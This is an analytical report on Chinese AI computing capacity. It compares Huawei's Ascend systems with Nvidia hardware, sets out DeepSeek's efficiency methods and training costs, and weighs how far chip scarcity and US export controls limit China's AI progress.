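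### Comparison with Nvidia's NVL72

The table shows SemiAnalysis's figures from April 2025, as given in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit arithmetic (petaflops) | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
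| Power (kW) | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop (kW) | 0.81 | 1.87 | 2.3 |

The current version of Patel and colleagues' article gives slightly less favourable figures for Huawei's system, with 4.1 times the NVL72's power and 2.5 times its power per unit of arithmetic. The calculations below use the 559 kW first reported. If the revision reflects only a higher power figure for Huawei's system, the power totals should be about 5% higher.

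Comparing whole systems favours Huawei, because a system can have any number of chips. A buyer with 384 Blackwell chips, in five and a third NVL72s, would have 960 petaflops, more than three times as much as CloudMatrix 384. The chips would not all be in one scale-up domain, but for many jobs that matters less than the extra computing power. Huawei's real advantage is memory capacity, which lets one system hold very large models and many long conversations at once.

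### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Zuo and colleagues tested how fast CloudMatrix 384 could run DeepSeek-R1 for users. They ran prefill and decoding on separate groups of chips. They also stored the results for previously processed text in a shared pool of memory, where any chip could fetch them. Since the 910C doesn't support the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses, they converted the model to 8-bit integers. Its accuracy on 16 benchmarks stayed close to that of DeepSeek's own service.

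| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia H800 in DeepSeek's service |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Decoding | 1,943 | 1,850 |

The decoding result is believable because the two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth (3.2 and 3.35 TB/s). The lead in prefill is harder to explain, since the 910C is slower at arithmetic. Some of that lead probably comes from the test conditions, because Huawei used prompts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's figures are averages from a working service with requests of all lengths.

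The decoding figure also depends on users accepting a delay of up to 50 milliseconds per token. At that speed, each user gets about 20 tokens a second and a chip can serve about 97 users at once. When Zuo and colleagues required a token every 15 milliseconds, each chip's throughput fell to 538 tokens a second, enough for about eight users.

None of this is evidence that Ascend chips are good for training. A serving system handles many separate requests, and if a chip fails, the operator can send its work elsewhere. In a training run, thousands of chips must stay synchronized for weeks as they repeatedly update the same model, so one faulty chip or small numerical error can delay or ruin the whole run.

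### Software and the training record

Developers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software collection that almost all AI researchers use. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 and is much less mature. Software can matter as much as hardware. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as many tokens after a change of serving software.

vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, runs on Ascend through a separate plug-in that replaces large parts of the original code. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, a field study from July 2026, finds that the plug-in supports only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and that the supported features vary by version. Huawei has tried to make the Ascend 950 easier to program by adding hardware support for the programming style that CUDA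 uses.

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

Other developers have succeeded. Huawei trained its own 718-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that the run used 30% of the chips' peak arithmetic. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes how state-owned China Telecom worked with Huawei to train a series of models entirely on Ascend, the largest with more than a trillion parameters. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* that the food-delivery company Meituan built a 1.6-trillion-parameter model without Nvidia hardware, and credits Huawei's chips.

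A Huawei-led team also post-trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model with about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This is weaker evidence, because post-training is only the shorter stage that refines a model after it has learned from a huge body of text.

The best-documented recent case is China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview, from November 2026. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that the company pretrained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The model has 285 billion parameters, uses 17 billion of them per token, and came third in the November coding and agent rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026).

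It is therefore now possible to train a large model on Ascend. But those 8,192 chips equal only about 6,500 H100s, less than 1% of Abilene, so the run is little evidence about training at Stargate's scale. DeepSeek plans to use its new Ascend 950DTs to run models, not to train them, even though Huawei designed the chip with training in mind, according to 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026).

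### How many systems would match Abilene

An H100 does 0.989 petaflops on 16-bit numbers, and Epoch AI puts Abilene at 1.019 million H100-equivalents. Matching it with CloudMatrix 384 would take:

300 petaflops ÷ 0.989 ≈ 303 H100-equivalents per system

1,019,000 ÷ 303 ≈ 3,400 systems

3,400 × 384 ≈ 1.3 million chips

3,400 × 559 kW ≈ 1.9 GW

Abilene's computers use 824 MW, so the Chinese version would need 2.3 times as much electricity. If the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100 in practice, as DeepSeek reportedly found, the totals rise to 1.7 million chips and 2.5 GW. Based on the chips' peak speeds, matching only the six buildings Oracle has confirmed would take about 2,500 systems, 970,000 chips and 1.4 GW.

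Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 Ascend 910C supernodes, its term for systems like CloudMatrix 384 (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each has all 384 chips, together they equal about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 30% of Abilene, spread across many sites and owners.

### Whether cheap electricity makes up for inefficient chips

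Patel, Nishball and Xie argue that Huawei can afford an inefficient system because China has plenty of electricity. They point out that China has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Power has also become cheaper. Tom's Hardware reports that the average price fell from about $91 per megawatt-hour in 2022 to $56 in some regions in 2025. At the lower price, the extra 1.06 GW needed to match Abilene would cost

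1,060 MW × 8,760 hours × $56 ≈ $520 million a year

This figure leaves out cooling, but it is less than 2% of the $31.2 billion that Abilene cost to build. The argument about electricity is right for a site of this size, because inefficiency adds little to the total cost.

Electricity can't replace missing chips, however. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei had made about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025, and another 430,000 are expected in 2026. The total of 1.04 million would still fall about a fifth short of matching one Abilene. Patel and colleagues similarly say that chips, not power, are China's constraint.

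DeepSeek appears to have found power for its planned data centre in Inner Mongolia before it could get the chips. 快科技 reports that the site is designed for about a gigawatt and that its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs will provide only part of its computing power. The order could take more than a year to fill because Huawei also has other customers to supply.

Power would matter more at the scale of the whole Stargate programme. Reaching 20 million H100-equivalents with CloudMatrix 384 would take about 37 GW, more than three times New York City's peak demand. It would also take 25 million chips, so Huawei's chip supply would become the limit long before China's electricity supply.

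### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can join up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei can't keep the network non-blocking at that size. In CloudMatrix 384, a 48-port switch has one port for each of the 48 servers. At eight chips per server, 8,192 chips would fill 1,024 servers, far too many for one such switch to connect. To keep the network non-blocking, Huawei would need more layers of switches, each with as much capacity as the one below, and many more optical links.

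The system connects its chips in a hierarchy. According to Epoch AI, each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, but data for a distant pod has to pass through links that many chips share, so it may have to wait. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s per chip, which probably means 1 TB/s in each direction. This is the speed of a chip's connection to the network, and data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between one half of the system and the other, which would show how serious the bottleneck is.

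Programmers can avoid much of the problem by keeping the heaviest traffic within a rack or pod, for instance by placing a model's experts close together. That depends on good software, which is Huawei's weakest area. Nvidia is also enlarging its domains and plans a 576-chip system for 2028.

Huawei first showed the Atlas 950 publicly in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Li (2026), in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. Huawei says that Ascend 950 supernodes are now in commercial use, but the systems it has offered so far are much smaller than the full design. The cloud service it scheduled for 30 September in China and 30 November abroad uses a 1,024-chip system, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The version announced for an October conference in Jinan also had 1,024 chips, in 16 cabinets,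 according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026).

Customers' installations are similar in size. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that China Telecom's Shanghai branch and Huawei opened a cluster for up to 1,024 chips in September. Another, costing about $150 million, opened in the southern city of Shantou in November. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that would buy at most 7,500 chips. There is no sign yet of a complete 8,192-chip system in operation.

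The 1,024-chip version does one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) on 8-bit numbers, about as much as 500 H100s. Matching Abilene would take about 2,000 of these systems, containing about 2 million chips. That is more chips than it would take with CloudMatrix 384, and over six times as many 950DTs as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The Ascend 960 should reduce the number of chips needed. In September, Huawei presented a 4,096-chip system that does 8 exaflops on 8-bit numbers, about as much as 4,000 H100s. Its optical parts sit close to the chips, so 5,500 new units replace 40,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kW, TechNode reports. About 250 of these systems would match Abilene, but they would still need a million chips of a kind Huawei has yet to launch.

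## Efficient models as a response to scarce chips

DeepSeek became well known for training strong AI models with few chips. Its success made it look promising for Chinese laboratories to get more from each chip instead of trying to match Stargate's number of chips. DeepSeek's savings are large, but American companies can use the same methods because DeepSeek publishes them. DeepSeek's founder also reportedly considers computing power China's biggest disadvantage in AI.

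### How DeepSeek-V3 saves computing power

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and later built R1 on it. Both are mixture-of-experts models. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

For each token, a small part of the model scores the experts and sends the token to those with the highest scores. If it always chose the same few experts, the chips that hold them would be overloaded while the others sat idle. DeepSeek therefore lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises the scores of underused ones.

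Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 18 times as many at the same size:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 operations

A dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably perform better than V3, so a smaller dense model could match V3. The real saving is therefore less than eighteenfold.

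V3 also needs less memory for long conversations. A language model stores data called keys and values for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. The chip has to read this store, the KV cache, every time it produces a token. V3 compresses the keys and values, so each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 32,768 in a standard design with the same number of attention heads.

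The third saving comes from low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's large multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. An H800 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, and they take up half the memory. Rounding errors can spoil a training run, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.

### V3's reported training cost

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training. The number of operations offers a way to check this:

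3.3 × 10^24 ÷ (2,664,000 × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion operations per second

DeepSeek's training throughput works out to 34% of the H800's peak on 16-bit numbers, or 17% of its peak on 8-bit numbers. Huawei reported 30% for its own large training run on Ascend chips, so DeepSeek's figure is believable. Pre-training would have taken 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s.

DeepSeek's full training run cost $5.6 million, assuming each GPU rented for $2 an hour. DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

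If Abilene's million H100-equivalents worked as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s, they could do the same number of operations in about 2.6 hours. No real training run would divide so evenly across that many chips, but the comparison shows how much more a company could do with DeepSeek's methods and OpenAI's hardware.

### DeepSeek's models in 2026

DeepSeek's next generation comes in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The table uses the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the same formula as before.

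| Model | Parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| V4-Flash | 284 | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1,600 | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10^24 |

Training V4-Flash took about a quarter fewer operations than training V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model beats the base model of V3.2, an improved version of V3 from 2025, on most benchmarks.

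DeepSeek has used more computing power to train its models despite such gains. Training V4-Pro took three times as many operations as training V3. Computing power for post-training has grown even faster. For V3, post-training took 0.2% as many chip hours as pre-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that post-training for V3.2 used more than 10% as much computing power as pre-training.

Much of the recent progress is in processing long texts. V3.2 picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens for each new one. In a text of about 131,000 tokens, that is one in 64, although a scoring step that takes less compute still has to process all of them. V4 also merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 does and 10% of the KV cache.

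DeepSeek puts V4's KV cache at about 2% of the size of a common design's. For a million tokens in a 60-layer model, that would reduce the cache from about 246 GB, more than the 144 GB of memory on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, to about 5 GB. V4 also stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers, which halves the memory they need compared with 8-bit numbers, though current chips don't do the arithmetic any faster. These savings are especially useful to Huawei because it is short of high-bandwidth memory.

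V4 also puts less strain on the links between chips. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, so that a chip can work on one group while data for the next is arriving. This made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. DeepSeek calculates that 1 GB/s of link speed is enough for 6.1 trillion operations per second. At that ratio, an Ascend 910C would need about 123 GB/s at its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, or twice that on 8-bit numbers, and CloudMatrix 384 gives it about 400 GB/s. The same kind of overlap helped DeepSeek train V3 on H800s, which Nvidia made with slower links to comply with the first US controls.

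DeepSeek now serves many users of V4.1 Flash, a newer version, from Ascend 950s. In a two-hour sample reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the average request had 98,000 tokens of input, the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. Most of the input was already cached from earlier requests, so the wait would be longer for new text.

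Ascend chips have so far mainly run DeepSeek's models, not trained them. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on Ascend, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that the training could take place in 2027. After DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend, success with V5 would be the best evidence yet that the chips are good enough for training. The plan is unconfirmed and hard to reconcile with the report that DeepSeek wants its new 950DTs for running models.

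### How far Chinese models trail

DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro is 3 to 6 months behind the best US models in reasoning. On standard benchmarks, the model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and falls slightly short of GPT-5.4. Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang, DeepSeek's founder, puts China's AI industry as a whole 6 to 18 months behind. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese model had trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023.

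DeepSeek's estimate is probably too favourable, because the company compared V4-Pro only with models that US companies had already released. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a company can serve or how many AI agents it can run at once, both of which depend directly on its chips.

Chinese laboratories have kept using American chips through four years of export controls. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an Epoch AI study of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, found that developers had trained more than 90% of them on Western hardware. The seven-month lag therefore reflects restricted access to Nvidia rather than dependence on Huawei, and its small size doesn't show that chips matter little.

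### What Chinese companies and analysts say

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, made the best-known case for working with weaker chips in a June 2025 interview with the *People's Daily*. He said that Huawei's chips were a generation behind American ones, but that mathematics could make up for physics, and clusters of chips for the weakness of single chips. CloudMatrix 384 and DeepSeek's models support his claim for individual systems. But clusters use more chips, so they worsen China's overall shortage.

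Liang is much less optimistic, if the leaked minutes of a 2026 meeting with investors are genuine. In the extracts in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), he says that DeepSeek believes in scaling and that only a lack of computing power holds it back. He thinks Silicon Valley's talk of scaling reaching its limit doesn't apply to China, because Chinese laboratories are nowhere near that point. He also says that a shortage of chips limits researchers' skill, because they can run fewer experiments and so learn less.

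Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Yicai Global published *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round after the remarks spread online, which suggests the remarks are real. Still, a founder raising money has a reason to emphasise what more hardware could do. DeepSeek does make a similar point in its own paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which attributes the weakness of open models partly to too little computing power in post-training.

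Tencent and Alibaba gave similar warnings when the US restricted overseas rentals in November 2026. Kok and colleagues report that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said a future version of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that it might reduce its long-term target for data centres.

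Analysts quoted in China's state media are calmer but don't deny the problem. According to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute expects existing H20s and H200s to keep current services running for another 6 to 12 months. He thinks expanding clusters to train the next generation of models will be harder.

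Some in China have questioned whether projects on Stargate's scale are needed. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in March 2025 that he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data centres and that American plans to spend $500 billion weren't entirely necessary. He may be right about the bubble, but Wu's warning suggests that Alibaba itself wants more computing power than it can now expect to get.

Liang also reportedly told investors that too many Chinese companies are training large models, which spreads scarce chips thinly, and that three or four would be enough. Merging their efforts would allow larger training runs but wouldn't increase China's total supply of chips.

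### Whether efficiency can replace chips

A company's effective computing power is its physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If a new method doubles efficiency and only Chinese companies use it, their disadvantage halves. If both countries use it, the ratio stays the same. By the rough estimate given earlier, Chinese firms have 3.3 million H100-equivalents, while Stargate's plans come to 20 million:

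20 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 6

(2 × 20) ÷ (2 × 3.3) ≈ 6

Both countries can usually use the same efficiency methods. DeepSeek publishes its papers and models, and the software it released in December 2026 for Huawei's Ascend chips also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The largest US companies publish much less about their methods, so they probably gain more from DeepSeek than it gains from them. Memory-saving methods are a partial exception, because they help most on chips that are short of memory, such as Huawei's.

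Efficiency does make any fixed level of capability cheaper for everyone. A sixfold disadvantage then becomes a delay, and the delay depends on how fast effective computing power grows. McGuire notes that the computing power for the largest training runs has grown by 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a laboratory with a sixth of its rival's chips reaches the rival's present level after

ln 6 ÷ ln 4.2 ≈ 1.25 years

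If shared methods also became three times as efficient every year, the combined growth would be 12.6 times, and the delay would fall to

ln 6 ÷ ln 12.6 ≈ 0.7 years

or about eight and a half months. This is only an illustration, since Stargate's chips are mostly still to come and nobody puts all of a country's chips into one training run. But it explains how Chinese models can stay within months of American ones despite a large disadvantage in hardware. It also assumes that Chinese computing power grows as fast as American. If Huawei's output stays small and the rental rule holds, the ratio will get worse and the delay longer.

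Efficiency can substitute for chips in serving users if people don't use AI much more as it gets cheaper. DeepSeek permanently cut V4-Pro's price by 75% in May 2026, to 3 yuan (about 45 cents) per million tokens, according to Caixin Global (2026). Liang reportedly said that doubling the price would hardly change how much people use. But he also said DeepSeek had first set the price high because it feared too much demand. That is hard to reconcile with his first remark, and it suggests DeepSeek didn't have enough chips.

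### Why Chinese companies invest less

McGuire wrote in December 2025 that US cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and cited a Goldman Sachs forecast that the ratio would reach nine by 2027. He attributed the difference mainly to Chinese companies' lack of access to AI chips. Chinese companies might also invest less because they have less money, expect less demand or have chosen a cheaper strategy.

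The ratio probably exaggerates the difference in computing power. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data centre's owner makes the investment.

Events in 2026 mostly support McGuire's explanation. Chinese companies bought American chips when they could. Global Times reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in Nvidia's fiscal third quarter, before shipments stopped. DeepSeek must wait more than a year for Ascend chips it has ordered. Shan and Patel (2026) likewise conclude in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, written for SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs.

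The income from each chip also suggests that DeepSeek would buy more if it could. It says that an Ascend running V4.1 Flash brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at its off-peak prices, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. Suppose the chip costs $32,000, which is Epoch AI's assumed price plus Huawei's 60% increase:

$32,000 ÷ $17.60 ≈ 1,820 hours, or 76 days

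This leaves out electricity, the rest of the server and all the hours when the chip is less busy. Liang's own figure of ten months to recover the cost of equipment is more realistic. Few investments pay back even that fast, and a company with customers waiting would normally buy more equipment.

Money would become a limit at Stargate's scale. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round. That would pay for about 240,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's cost for each, or a quarter of Abilene. Liang reportedly acknowledges that China invests less capital in AI than the United States, and says that DeepSeek can't afford American prices for labeling its training data. Beijing's decision to keep out 600,000 H200s has lowered investment too. But in late 2026 the companies with money to spend were short of chips, so scarcity best explains why they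 weren't spending more.

### Whether the controls speed up self-reliance

McGuire argues that Huawei's small output shows the controls work. Blablová and Rahman also expect China to have a substantial disadvantage in scaling AI until at least 2030, although they think Chinese developers can still train leading models at a higher cost.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, puts more weight on how China has responded. Its *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the controls limit China's access to the best chips in the short run. But it argues that they have also made Chinese companies want Chinese chips and equipment, which decades of industrial policy had failed to do. Chinese chip-equipment makers' share of their home market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, and the research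 firm TrendForce expects Chinese designers to have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026.

Market shares are weak evidence of progress, however. If Nvidia sells nothing in China, Chinese companies' share approaches 100% even if they make no more chips than before. The controls also can't be the only cause of the campaign for self-reliance, which began in 2014, long before they were imposed.

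DeepSeek's work on Ascend is better evidence for CSIS's view. Huawei has long lacked good software, and DeepSeek, one of China's best laboratories, is now writing it and giving it away. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, perhaps by 2027. According to eWeek's *Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said in May 2026 that Nvidia had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei because of the controls, though he has an interest in selling there.

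Higher demand for Ascend chips doesn't increase their supply while Huawei lacks memory and SMIC lacks the best machines. CSIS's argument is strongest against a policy that restricts only finished chips, which gives Huawei customers without limiting its supplies, but the United States also restricts the memory and the machines. Selling China more Nvidia chips might not slow its push for self-reliance, because Beijing turned away H200s to protect the market for Chinese chips.
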